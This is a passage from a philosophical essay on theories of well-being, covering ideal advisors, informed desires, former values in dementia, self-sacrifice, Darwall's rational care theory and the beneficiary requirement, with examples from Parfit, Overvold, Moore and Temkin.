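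A person may also have more than one advisor, since Maria at twenty and Maria at sixty could give conflicting advice even if both were fully informed. Yudkowsky's proposal would face this problem for all of humankind. Voorhoeve shows why it is hard to choose between such advisors with the example of Paul, an artist who might come to welcome a banker's life that he now rates poorly. If the later Paul's informed preferences determine how good the change is, the artist's present interest in what sort of person he becomes isn't adequately represented. If the earlier Paul's do, the banker's welfare depends on values that may be quite alien to him. Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different conceptions of welfare can recognise as valuable.

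### Improving the advisor less, or doing without her

Giving the advisor less information is one way to keep her close to the actual person. If Lonnie learned only that he was dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, he would probably want clear fluids, and he would still recognisably be Lonnie.

Consulting an informed version of the person works well for plain factual mistakes, but less well for larger choices. Hawkins mentions the tennis player John McEnroe, who described feeling empty after reaching the top of the game. She also cites Beth, a happy accountant in one of Railton's essays who wants above all to be a writer but finds, when she tries it, that she isn't suited to the life. People like this may already know the ordinary facts about the career they want, but they don't know how they would respond to living it. Giving them that knowledge might change them considerably. The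 theorist also has to say which facts to supply, without simply choosing the ones that bear on the person's good.

Rosati's own proposal lets the actual person judge whether the improvements are acceptable. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she defends a version of *internalism*, the view that something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it. Her version has two levels. Something can be good for a person only if:

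1. under certain conditions, and thinking of her actual situation as one she was about to enter, she would care about that thing for her actual self; and
2. under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself under those other conditions.

Ordinary optimal conditions are fairly undemanding. She has to be awake, sober, calm and thinking rationally, and she mustn't overlook readily available information.

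Lonnie would presumably care, on a good day, about what he would want if he knew why he felt ill. But Maria may not care what she would want after an education that left her contemptuous of ordinary human life. If she doesn't, the wishes she would have after that education can't determine her good. She can then answer Sobel's advisor without first assigning her life a value.

However, Rosati's test is only a necessary condition, so it can rule out some advisors without showing that the remaining ones are right. Maria might also approve of the conditions and then be appalled by the verdict. David Enoch's challenge to explain why anyone should idealise at all still needs an answer. Sometimes the problem is the person's ordinary judgement. A man who grew up in a sect, for example, may care only about what he would want after more of its teaching.

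Another response is that welfare doesn't depend on an idealised judge. Hawkins (2019) argues in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* that how good a choice is for a person depends on the good and bad things in the future it leads to, and that these depend on what she and her world will be like then. Neither her present desires nor what she would want if she were fully informed makes a future good for her.

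Hawkins gives the example of Sharon, a painter with recurrent major depression, who sees her illness as a sign of her creativity and is reluctant to take medication. Suppose the medication would end the depressions but also change her personality so that she gave up her career as an artist. She would find other work just as fulfilling, accomplish more in it, and be able to maintain loving relationships. She would look back on the change as an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks it is plausible that the change would be good for Sharon, even though Sharon doesn't want it now.

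On this view, an ideal advisor is at most a good source of evidence. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because they will help Lonnie, and Sobel's advisor is mistaken about Maria. The theorist then has to explain, without relying on anyone's informed wishes, what makes a future good. Hawkins also acknowledges that her view, without some qualification, seems to count too many radical changes as good. A drug that gave Sharon entirely new values and made her very contented might count as good for her, however little of her present personality survived.

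### Former values and present enjoyment

The better-informed judges considered so far are imaginary, but a person with dementia may once have been a better-informed judge of her own life. In her earlier paper, Hawkins describes Rupina, who wrote an advance directive (instructions for her future medical care) saying that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she shouldn't receive treatment for any potentially fatal condition. Rupina knew that the disease progresses slowly and that some patients seem happy. She wanted to avoid distress, but she also disliked the thought of her life ending with a demented phase. She is now in the middle stage of the disease, is content most of the time, still cares about many things, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia, antibiotics will probably save her.

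Hawkins reports that Ronald Dworkin and Jeff McMahan both argued that letting a patient like Rupina die would be best for her. Dworkin distinguished a person's *experiential interests*, such as having pleasant experiences, from her *critical interests*, which reflect her judgements about what makes her life good. He thought critical interests mattered more, and that the last stage of a life could affect the whole, much as a final scene affects a play. So following Rupina's old wish could still be good for her, even though she can no longer appreciate it.

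Hawkins disagrees on the basis of her *non-alienness principle*, a stricter form of resonance than Railton's. Under this principle, something can be intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. The response can be a feeling or a judgement, but she must be able to have it as she is, with no improvement except awareness of the thing. The principle allows a child to benefit from broccoli she hates, because broccoli contributes to the health she needs for playing football and turning cartwheels.

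Hawkins also argues that something is good for a person only if it is good for her at some time. Since Rupina is afraid of dying and won't respond positively to it, dying isn't good for her, and the antibiotics are. This conclusion concerns only her welfare. Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy is a reason to follow the directive anyway. She also stresses that, unlike Rupina, many people with Alzheimer's are frequently frightened or anxious.

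Ordinary changes of mind give some support to Hawkins's suspicion of old wishes. In another of her examples, Fariya spends years wanting above all to publish her poems, then decides to become a literary critic instead. She no longer cares about the poems, and publishing them would damage her new career. Hawkins thinks that anyone who had them published now would harm Fariya, and that her old desire wouldn't count at all. But she recognises that Dworkin's supporters can reply that Fariya rejected her old ambition, whereas Rupina only forgot hers.

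Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, develops this difference into a defence of former values. People's present values normally replace their earlier ones because people have revised the earlier ones. Someone can ask Fariya why she gave up poetry and reasonably expect an answer. But if dementia takes away a person's ability to understand what she used to value, she hasn't revised that value, so it remains her last authentic judgement on the matter. Franklin-Hall calls the result an *enduring interest*.

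Franklin-Hall prefers everyday examples because he thinks questions of life and death can distract from the issue. In one, Mr Amato used to care about privacy and propriety but now walks half-dressed around a care home without minding. In another, Ms Bell used to want certain heirlooms to stay in her family but now takes joy in giving them away. Franklin-Hall thinks former values like these can still matter if dementia has removed the ability to reconsider them, though they count alongside the person's present concerns and don't automatically override them.

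He also argues that Hawkins's principle goes wrong about timing. In his example, Jay, who abandoned his family twenty-five years ago, has apologised to his daughter Kate and hopes that she will forgive him. She does, and leaves him a message. Jay hears and understands it, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies before he can recover. According to the non-alienness principle, Kate's forgiveness didn't benefit him, because he knew about it and didn't respond positively. Franklin-Hall thinks that Jay's stable outlook matters more than his reaction while he was ill. Once people accept this, he says, they are close to recognising former values that someone lost through dementia.

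But Ms Bell's case may differ from Jay's more than Franklin-Hall suggests. Jay still cared about Kate's forgiveness when the message annoyed him, just as a sleeping mother still cares about her children. Ms Bell may not care about the heirlooms even in this sense, because no amount of rest would bring the concern back. So one can agree with Franklin-Hall about Jay and still count only the underlying concerns a person has now. He acknowledges that this is the most plausible basis for his opponents' view.

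When past and present values conflict, Franklin-Hall uses an advisor adapted from Railton's. He imagines the person as she was just before the impairment, observing her present self, sympathising with that self's current priorities, and knowing that she is about to take that self's place. This advisor's knowledge is far less extraordinary than A+'s. She may well change her mind, because people can be too pessimistic about life with dementia. An unimpaired Rupina, for example, might withdraw the directive if she saw how much she now enjoyed her days.

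But however much sympathy the earlier Rupina felt, she might find the prospect of becoming this patient humiliating and still want the doctors to withhold antibiotics. Sobel's advisor looked at an ordinary life as if it were a life with severe brain damage, and the present Rupina's life is close to being one. It is hard to believe that the earlier Rupina's preference would make dying good for the present Rupina. Her old values may give her family a reason to respect the directive, but by dying she would lose time that she would have enjoyed and gain nothing that she could ever care about.

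Mr Amato's case is less clear, because keeping him dressed burdens him very little, and many people would want their own families to do the same for them. But it may not benefit him. Franklin-Hall says he is happy for readers who believe in interests other than welfare to take his argument to be about those interests. On that interpretation, Mr Amato's children may have a good reason to keep him dressed, even though it doesn't make his life go better.

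## Informed desires for things that do not affect one's own life

Keeping Mr Amato dressed would satisfy a wish that he no longer has. A wish that a person still has, and would keep no matter how much she learned, seems more closely tied to her welfare. But people also have such wishes about strangers and distant wars, and it is hard to believe that their own lives go better whenever one comes true.

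Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger later recovers, Parfit never hears of it. On the simplest desire theory of welfare, which Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, what is best for someone is what would best fulfil all his desires throughout his life. A desire is fulfilled if the wanted thing happens, whatever the person feels, so the theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

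More information wouldn't solve the problem, because Parfit's wish didn't rest on a mistake. If he had known the stranger's whole life story, he would presumably have wanted the recovery at least as much. Barrett (2025) makes the general point in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a desire can be informed, rational and well worth having, and still be about something outside the person's own welfare. Railton's formula has the same difficulty if an informed self would want the actual self to care about strangers.

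### Whether anyone could knowingly make a sacrifice

A related objection comes from Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*. It is aimed at theories that identify a person's welfare with what she most wants, all things considered, when she has complete information. The argument runs as follows:

1. What is best for a person is whatever she would most want to do if she were fully informed.
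2. A person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do.
3. So a fully informed person who acts voluntarily does what is best for her.
4. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily and correctly foresees that an alternative would have been better for her.
5. So a fully informed person can never sacrifice herself.

The conclusion is absurd, and Overvold gives a case to show it. A father who isn't rich wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself in a way that looks like an accident, and all four sons finish college and lead happy lives. If premise 1 is true, the father did what was best for himself.

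In premise 2, Overvold uses "want" broadly enough to include any motive, so a person who acts from duty wants to do her duty. This is his reply to the objection that people sometimes act from duty and against their desires. Premise 4 is also hard to fault. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* lists his conditions for self-sacrifice: the person expects to lose well-being, acts voluntarily, and correctly predicts that an available alternative would have served her better. A donor who is better off giving her money away, because she would have felt so guilty about keeping it, hasn't sacrificed anything overall, however generous she was. That leaves premise 1 as the one to question. Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory was one of Overvold's targets, came to agree that some desires must not count.

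Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that a desire theory can count every desire and still allow for sacrifice. Premise 1 ranks a person's possible lives by which one she now prefers. Heathwood would instead score each life by adding up the desires satisfied in it, weighted by strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. The life with the highest score is best for her, whatever she thinks of it beforehand.

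Suppose the father's short life contains one great satisfaction, his sons' education, worth 100, and some frustrations near the end that subtract 20, leaving a balance of 80. If he lived on, he would be unable to pay for college and would sometimes feel guilty, but he would get over it and have many good years. Suppose this longer life contains satisfactions worth 1,000 and frustrations that subtract 200, leaving a balance of 800. The father knows all this and still prefers the short life, which has a balance 720 lower.

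This reply requires that a fully informed person could prefer a life in which she gets less of what she will want. Heathwood defends this with the example of a good Samaritan to whom an evil genius offers two lives. In the first, she lives in luxury and wants to, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares that they do. The first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she picks the second because she is benevolent when she chooses.

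Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, supports the same step with a different kind of case. Suppose that a woman would prefer life A to life B whichever she led. If she led A, she would feel neutral about it and dislike the thought of B. If she led B, she would be pleased with it, though she would have been even more pleased with A. Bykvist argues that B is good for her and A isn't, because what matters is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it. A therefore can't be the better life for her, even though she would always prefer it.

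I think this answers Overvold's argument. Desire theories don't have to accept premise 1, and the father's death counts as a sacrifice, but only because he would have got over his disappointment. In a variant of the case, he never would. If he lives a long life, he enjoys most of his days and seldom thinks about college, but he still wants it for his sons more than everything else together. On this theory, neither the fulfilment nor the frustration of a desire is a feeling, so one enormous frustrated desire could outweigh all his good years. The theory would then imply that dying young was best for him, which is about as hard to believe as it was before.

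Heathwood considers a milder case. Alice would love to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Her choice seems to imply that she wants to volunteer more, and so gets more satisfaction from it. Heathwood answers that if she had gone dancing, she would have acquired new desires, such as for the song that was playing or the drink in her hand, and satisfying these might have given her a better evening. If we stipulate that she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that volunteering left her worse off. This answer is convincing for Alice, who loses one evening, but much less so for a father who loses decades.

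The reply has another unwelcome implication, which Heathwood accepts in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. In one example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and a drug that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of what you wanted. Heathwood says that the new life would be better for him, though he wouldn't choose it. None of this solves the problem of the stranger Parfit pitied, because a theory that counts every desire still counts Parfit's desire about the stranger. Heathwood writes that this problem has no generally accepted solution.

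### Which desires count towards welfare

The usual response is to count only some desires. Greaves and Lederman, for instance, say that a preference theory must count only self-regarding preferences and set aside preferences like those that lead someone to give to charity, though they admit that where to draw the line is a subtle matter. There are three main proposals.

Parfit's *Success Theory* counts only desires about one's own life. Overvold counts only desires for outcomes that logically require one's own existence at the time when they occur. A third proposal counts a desire only if the person is aware that it has been satisfied. They give different verdicts on whether a satisfied desire benefits the person who has it:

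| What the person wanted and got | About her own life | Requires her existence | She is aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's recovery, which she never hears of | No | No | No |
| A stranger's recovery, which she hears of | No | No | Yes |
| Her team's victory, which she watches | No | No | Yes |
| Doing her duty at great cost to herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success as a parent, which becomes clear after her death | Yes | No | No |

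All three exclude the original stranger, and none of them gets every case right.

Parfit explains what counts as being about one's own life by imagining himself as an exile who can never hear from his children. He wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is terrible for the child but doesn't make the exile's own life worse. Rephrasing his wish as a wish to live the life of someone whose children do well wouldn't change this. When a man cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where somebody later cut a cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. The exile's rephrased wish is about himself only in this empty sense. Suppose instead that his children fail because of how he brought them up: one is unemployable because of the education he chose, and another becomes a petty thief. Parfit thinks this does make the exile's life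 worse, even if he never finds out, because he wanted above all to be a successful parent and wasn't one.

The distinction is attractive because it separates what the exile did with his life from what merely happened to people he loves. Heathwood objects that it excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as strongly as they want almost anything for themselves, and a victory seems to be good for them. But this example is appealing partly because watching the game is exciting. If a fan slept through the game on a plane and died before anyone told her the score, it is much less clear that the victory did her any good.

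The Success Theory also seems to include too much. The father in Overvold's example may have wanted his sons to be educated and also wanted to be the man who gave them that education. The second desire is about his own life, and if it is strong enough, his death again counts as good for him.

Overvold's own restriction has a clearer rationale. An outcome that could occur whether or not a person exists seems logically irrelevant to her self-interest, and if it affects her indirectly, for example by making her happy, her desire for happiness will count. The restriction excludes the father's wish that his sons go to college, so his death is a sacrifice. But Barrett, following the philosopher David Velleman, objects that a person can't do her duty unless she exists, so her desire to do it still counts, even if she loses everything by doing it. Small changes in how a desire is worded also cause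 trouble. If Parfit had wanted the stranger to recover during Parfit's own lifetime, the wish would logically require Parfit's existence, but he would gain no more from the recovery.

Brandt accepted Overvold's criticism but not his remedy. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he calls the remedy counterintuitive and rejects desire theories altogether, partly because people don't think an event is worthwhile for them if they don't like it when it happens.

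Requiring awareness partly answers Brandt's complaint. But Barrett describes a version of the stranger case in which you keep hoping for the recovery for years and hear about it as soon as it happens. You may be pleased, and the pleasure may be good for you, but the recovery itself still doesn't seem to be. The requirement also excludes things that matter to people. Suppose a man strongly wants his friends not to deceive him, and they deceive him successfully until he dies. If a desire can affect his welfare only when he knows whether it has been satisfied, the deception did not harm him. Likewise, the exiled parent's failure did not harm the parent.

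The proposals differ most on posthumous wishes. On Overvold's view and on the awareness view, nothing that happens after a person's death can benefit or harm her. Parfit thinks that it can. Suppose that the exile's children fail only after he dies. If asked, he would have said that he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent. Parfit says we have already agreed that the failure can be bad for him although he never learns of it, and that his death only ensures that he never will.

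This argument is strong for people who accept that the living exile was harmed. Those who find posthumous harm absurd can instead conclude that the living exile wasn't harmed either. Or they can say that the living exile still has the wish when it fails and the dead man doesn't. Barrett leans toward this second reply. His example is someone who wants her friends to visit her grave, and he notes that intuitions about such cases vary widely. It isn't obvious that a graveside visit is part of her life, so someone could accept Parfit's view of the dead parent and still deny that the visit benefits her.

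Barrett instead proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. He thinks that people want things for someone's sake, as well as with a certain strength. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake, or he may want it for his own. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery didn't benefit Parfit. The father in Overvold's example wanted college for his sons' sake, so he could sacrifice himself for it. A mother who asks her son to wear a helmet "for me" wants his safety partly for her own sake, and Barrett thinks that this is why an accident would be bad for her as well as for her son.

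Of the proposals so far, this one handles the cases best. Barrett thinks that wanting something for someone's sake is a basic psychological fact, but his theory would also work with a deeper explanation that wasn't circular. One odd case remains, in which a person feels no connection to the stranger but wants him cured for her own sake. Barrett says that this desire is pointless, like wanting to count blades of grass, and that a theory of welfare has to deal with pointless desires anyway.

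### What someone who cares for a person should want for her

Caring for someone's sake is also the main idea of Darwall's (2002) theory in *Welfare and Rational Care*, which rejects the person's own desires as the measure of her good. He argues that what benefits a person is not the same as what she values or prefers, even if her preferences are rational, although helping people to realise their values nearly always does a good deal for their welfare.

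On Darwall's *rational care theory*, something is good for a person if and only if anyone should want it for her sake, insofar as they care for her. If a man despises himself and doesn't care whether he eats, a friend who cares about him should still want him to eat, so eating is good for him, whatever he himself would want. Metapsychology's review of *Welfare and Rational Care* quotes Darwall's remark that welfare gives reasons of an "agent-neutral" kind. Anybody who cares for the man can appreciate these reasons, which don't depend on his own point of view.

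The theory involves an imagined judge who cares for the man. No such person needs to exist, and if one does, she needn't gain anything when he eats, so in that respect she is a non-beneficiary observer. But her verdict always matches his welfare, because the theory defines his welfare by the wishes she should have for his sake and counts no others. If she also loves old mosaics, that preference has no bearing on what is good for him unless she should want a mosaic preserved for his sake.

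An obvious objection is that this definition is circular. Darwall writes that when we care for a person, we desire his good for its own sake. If caring for someone means wanting what is good for him, then the definition explains his good in terms of itself. Darwall answers that care is basic, an attitude we can recognise without first defining welfare. This is somewhat plausible, since people can tell that a nurse cares about a frightened child before they have a theory of what makes a child's life go well. The reviewer for Metapsychology nonetheless asks how anyone could identify care without presupposing the idea of welfare, and Barrett reports that Connie Rosati has made a similar objection.

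I think Barrett's examples bring out the more serious problem, although he uses them for another purpose. A parent says to a grown-up child, in effect, "You are very well off, but you live like a villain, and for your own sake I want you to be a good person, even if it makes you worse off." This seems to make sense. If the parent is right to want this, then on Darwall's theory becoming good benefits the child, contrary to what the parent said. Darwall could reply that the parent's wish comes from admiration for virtue and isn't part of caring. But then he needs a way to tell which of the parent's wishes belong to care. If he picks out the ones that concern the child's welfare, his account of welfare is circular again.

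Darwall could also say that the parent has the wrong idea of welfare, and that a decent life is better for the child than a comfortable and villainous one. His theory allows this reply because it defines "good for" but leaves open what a caring person should want. Many philosophers have thought that virtue benefits those who have it. Darwall treats "good", "interest", "well-being" and "benefit" as names for a single notion, but James Griffin, in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), isn't sure that there is one. If there are two, a parent might properly want both an enjoyable life and an admirable one for her child's sake, and only the first might be what the rest of us mean by welfare.

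### If the villagers want the mosaic preserved

In the original story of the mosaic, a judge from outside wanted it preserved and the villagers would have preferred to rest. Suppose instead that all 100 villagers want it preserved. They know everything relevant, including that nobody will ever see it. They want it preserved for no one's sake, just as Barrett thinks a person can simply want there to be beauty in the world, and they don't care who preserves it. Each would still enjoy a free day. Letting the mosaic crumble would cause each of them a little regret, but the day of rest would more than make up for it.

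Suppose each villager wants the mosaic preserved with a strength of 10 and wants the free day, after allowing for the regret, with a strength of 2. Their informed desires total 1,000 for preserving the mosaic and 200 for resting, so a judge who goes by the totals will choose the mosaic. If the villagers' desires for rest measure how much they would gain from it, and the mosaic's survival benefits none of them, this choice leaves each villager worse off by 2 and the village by 200.

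Harsanyi's observer would make the same choice if the utilities in his formula represented everything the villagers want. She let them rest earlier only because we assumed that their utilities reflected how their own lives went. In this case the taste for mosaics is the villagers' own, and they can't complain that the judge ignored them. But this idealised judge can also prefer an outcome that is better for none of the people affected, so the second premise of the original argument still holds.

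A defender of the Unrestricted Theory can deny that the mosaic benefits nobody. If satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it, each villager gains 10 from the mosaic and loses 2, so there are 100 beneficiaries. On that theory, the sum of informed desires could never favour an outcome that was good for nobody. But the theory also implies that Parfit gained from the recovery of a stranger he never heard of again. Anyone who rejects that implication has to leave some desires out of welfare, and then can't assume that the total of everyone's informed desires measures how well off people are.

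The result depends on which desires she leaves out. If she requires only awareness, the villagers benefit, because they know that the drains are working. On Parfit's theory they don't, though a villager might if he had made the mosaic his life's work and wanted to be the person who saved it. On Overvold's and Barrett's theories, the villagers gain nothing from the mosaic's survival.

The contrast is easiest to see in Darwall's theory. Suppose each villager has a friend who cares about her and is thinking only of what to want for her sake. The friend will give some weight to the mosaic, because the villager values it and will regret losing it, but that regret is smaller than the pleasure of a day off. If the mosaic affects her in no other way, then the 100 friends should all want the villagers to take the day off, while the 100 villagers all want to clear the drains.

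## Outcomes that are said to be better though better for no one

If the mosaic survives, as the 100 villagers wish, each of them is slightly worse off. Anyone who still calls this the better outcome has to reject the beneficiary requirement, the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The objection to non-beneficiary observers depends on that requirement, which so far has little support except that it sounds obvious.

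The beneficiary requirement is easy to confuse with the *Pareto principle*, which is common in economics. Temkin's *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014) describes the principle roughly as the claim that, when two outcomes contain the same people, a gain for one of them makes an outcome better as long as nobody loses. Under those conditions, a benefit to someone is sufficient for an outcome to be better, but the principle doesn't make such a benefit necessary, which is what the beneficiary requirement does. A person can therefore accept the Pareto principle and still prefer the village with the mosaic.

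The requirement also has several versions, depending on who counts as "someone" and on what the claim is about:

- *Anyone who ever exists.* One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in at least one of them.
- *Only those who exist either way.* One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both.
- *Reasons only.* Nobody has a reason to bring about one outcome rather than another unless it is better for someone. This leaves open which outcome is better.

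The requirement is harder to meet if it counts only people who exist in both outcomes. Any case that refutes the version counting everyone who ever exists therefore refutes this narrower version too.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued that apart from qualities of human beings, nothing seems good on reflection "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". People call scenery beautiful, but he thought no one would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He knew that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he concluded that it is reasonable to seek beauty and knowledge only if they contribute to happiness or to the perfection of human existence.

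G. E. Moore quotes this passage in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903) and replies that he does consider it rational. He asks readers to imagine the most beautiful world they can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. He stipulates that no human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist, and that it would be good to do what we could to produce it.

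If no animals live there either, neither world is better for anyone. So if the beautiful world is better, the requirement is false whether it counts everyone who ever exists or only those who exist either way. Moore also rejects the version about reasons. He says that if nothing better than beauty could result from our efforts, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful.

Readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing a heap of filth is unpleasant, so their preference may be a reaction to a sight that, by stipulation, nobody sees. Moore can answer that people often judge things they picture without imagining themselves there, as when they condemn a murder that had no witnesses. But he fills the ugly world with whatever is most disgusting *to us*, and it is odd for human disgust to matter where there are no humans.

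This difficulty is less serious for an ideal observer theorist who adopts the constitutive reading. Firth's observer pictures both worlds as vividly as if she were perceiving them, and on this reading her reaction determines which is better. The theorist can therefore agree with Moore's verdict without sharing his view that beauty has value independently of anyone's attitudes.

Moore's claims for unseen beauty were modest. In this passage he also says that in any actual choice, some possible effects on conscious beings ought to be preferred to the mere existence of beauty. In Chapter VI of the same book, he says the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports that critics strongly contested the claim about the two worlds, and that Moore implicitly abandoned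 it in *Ethics* (1912), where he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

The concession in *Principia* does not save the requirement, because even a tiny value can make one world better than another when nobody gains or loses. The change of mind in 1912 is more serious, but a good can involve consciousness without being good for the person who is conscious, as in Moore's account of punishment in *Principia*. He thought the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. Suppose a man's viciousness has a value of −10 and his pain, considered by itself, has a value of −5. If he deserves the pain, the combination may have an additional value of, say, +8. The total is then −7, which is better than the −10 of vice without pain, although the only person affected is worse off.

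### Nature with nobody to value it

Some people who find Moore's example too remote would say something similar about wild places on Earth. As Taliaferro points out, an ideal observer needn't be concerned only with human beings. But if she wants a marsh to survive for the sake of its frogs and herons, those animals benefit from its survival. Her preference conflicts with the requirement only if she wants something like a lifeless canyon to survive even though no creature benefits.

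In *No Good Fit* (2009), Krister Bykvist criticises the *fitting-attitude analysis*, on which something is good if it is fitting to favour it. He imagines a state of affairs with happy egrets but nobody who favours anything. This seems good, but if somebody in it came to favour it, it would no longer be a state of affairs without favourers. Philosophers call cases like this *solitary goods*.

The egrets benefit from being happy, so the case is consistent with the beneficiary requirement. The case is instead a problem for theories that explain goodness by an attitude, including the constitutive reading of the ideal observer theory. If the observer had to exist in the outcome she was judging, she could never prefer the one with only the egrets. But Firth's observer is hypothetical, so she can consider an outcome in which she does not exist. Francesco Orsi's *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*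 (2013) similarly defends the fitting-attitude analysis by appealing to attitudes that people can have when merely contemplating a state of affairs.

Bykvist also raises a "distance problem". How strongly it is fitting to favour something may not match how good it is, perhaps because it is fitting for people to care more about what is close to them. Orsi replies by adding a veil of ignorance to the analysis. Firth's condition of disinterestedness should help in much the same way, since the egrets' distance from an ideal observer can't make her care less about them.

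### When different people would exist

Derek Parfit identified a problem for the requirement in ordinary choices about the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a community deciding whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. The policy it chooses will gradually affect whom people marry and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different person. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the community had chosen the other policy.

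Suppose that conservation would lead to a million future people with a welfare of 80 each. Depletion would lead to a different million with a welfare of 40 each, whose lives would still be well worth living. People alive now would have 60 each if they conserve and 61 if they don't. Depletion seems clearly worse, but it is hard to say whom it would harm. This difficulty is called the *non-identity problem*. The future people with 40 couldn't complain that conservation would have been better for them, because they would never have existed if people had conserved.

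The only people who exist under both policies are those alive now, and conservation leaves each of them worse off by 1. If only people who exist either way count as beneficiaries, conservation can't be the better outcome, however badly off future generations would be under depletion, and few people would accept that conclusion.

Ranking outcomes by the interests of these people alone causes another problem. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with two people.

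| | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 10 | 20 | Never exists |
| Outcome Y | Never exists | 10 | 20 |
| Outcome Z | 20 | Never exists | 10 |

Only Bob exists in both X and Y, and X is better for him. Only Cara exists in both Y and Z, and Y is better for her. If we count only people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared, X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. But only Ann exists in both Z and X, and Z is better for her, so Z is also better than X. Temkin says that a view of this kind threatens the *transitivity* of "better than", the assumption that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must also be better than Z. He also thinks the view is especially difficult to reject in some cases. Anyone unwilling to give up transitivity therefore has a good reason to count people who exist in only one of the outcomes.

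On the version that counts anyone who ever exists, conservation may be better for the million people with 80, if existing is better for them than never existing. But many philosophers think this comparison makes no sense. If one of these people had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse, so it is hard to see how existing could be better for her. If these philosophers are right, conservation isn't better for anyone, and this version fails too.

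A defender could weaken the requirement to say that a better outcome must either be better for someone or be good for someone who exists only in that outcome. Conservation would meet this weaker requirement, which relies on the view that being created can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, cites Jeff McMahan and Parfit for this view.

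Rabenberg denies that any outcome is good for anyone, though he accepts that one outcome can be better for a person than another. His argument relies on outcomes that are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better for you but they aren't exactly equal. For example, a trip to the cinema may be on a par with a trip to the zoo, and slightly tastier popcorn needn't make the cinema trip better. Similarly, 100 hours of intense pleasure mixed with intense pain might be on a par with 100 hours of unconsciousness. They would probably still be on a par if the unconsciousness ended with a minute of moderate pleasure or a minute of moderate pain.

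Rabenberg argues that if an outcome is good for you, so is anything on a par with it. If the hours ending in pleasure are good for you, then the mixture is too, and so are the hours ending in pain. But unconsciousness followed by pain isn't good for you, so the hours ending in pleasure aren't either. He thinks those hours would be good for you if anything were, which implies that nothing is.

The weak point seems to be the principle that anything on a par with a good outcome is also good. A slightly good outcome can be on a par with a second outcome that is itself on a par with a slightly bad one. Rabenberg gives three arguments for the principle, but many readers will find it easier to doubt than the claim that some outcomes are good for people. So Parfit's example may not refute the weakened requirement.

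### Sinners, saints and levelling down

Larry Temkin's best-known counterexample doesn't depend on puzzles about existence. Suppose that saints will have a welfare of 60 each whatever happens, while sinners will have either 90 each or 50 each. The second outcome is worse for the sinners and better for nobody. But Temkin thinks most people would find something bad about the wicked faring better than the good, even if this made things worse for no one.

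Anyone who is averse to all suffering, like Ada in Hale's case, may not share this reaction. But Temkin claims only that the sinners' prosperity is bad in one respect, and someone can agree and still think it is better overall for the sinners to have 90. According to the principle he calls the Slogan, an outcome cannot be better or worse in *any respect* unless it is in some respect better or worse for someone. The third premise of the argument about idealised judges is only that an outcome cannot be better *overall* without being better for someone. So refuting the Slogan does not automatically refute the premise.

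The most influential argument for the beneficiary requirement also concerns whether an outcome is better in one respect. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 100 and 50, written (100, 50), and a disaster reduces the first person to 50. The new outcome, (50, 50), is perfectly equal, but one person has lost 50 and nobody has gained. If equality is good in itself, the disaster has made things better in one way. Parfit named the objection to this implication the *levelling-down objection* in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. He pointed out that an egalitarian might have to say it would be in one way better if everyone who could see became blind. Many people find it incredible that there is anything good about such a change. The beneficiary requirement seems to explain why, since the change isn't better for anyone in any way.

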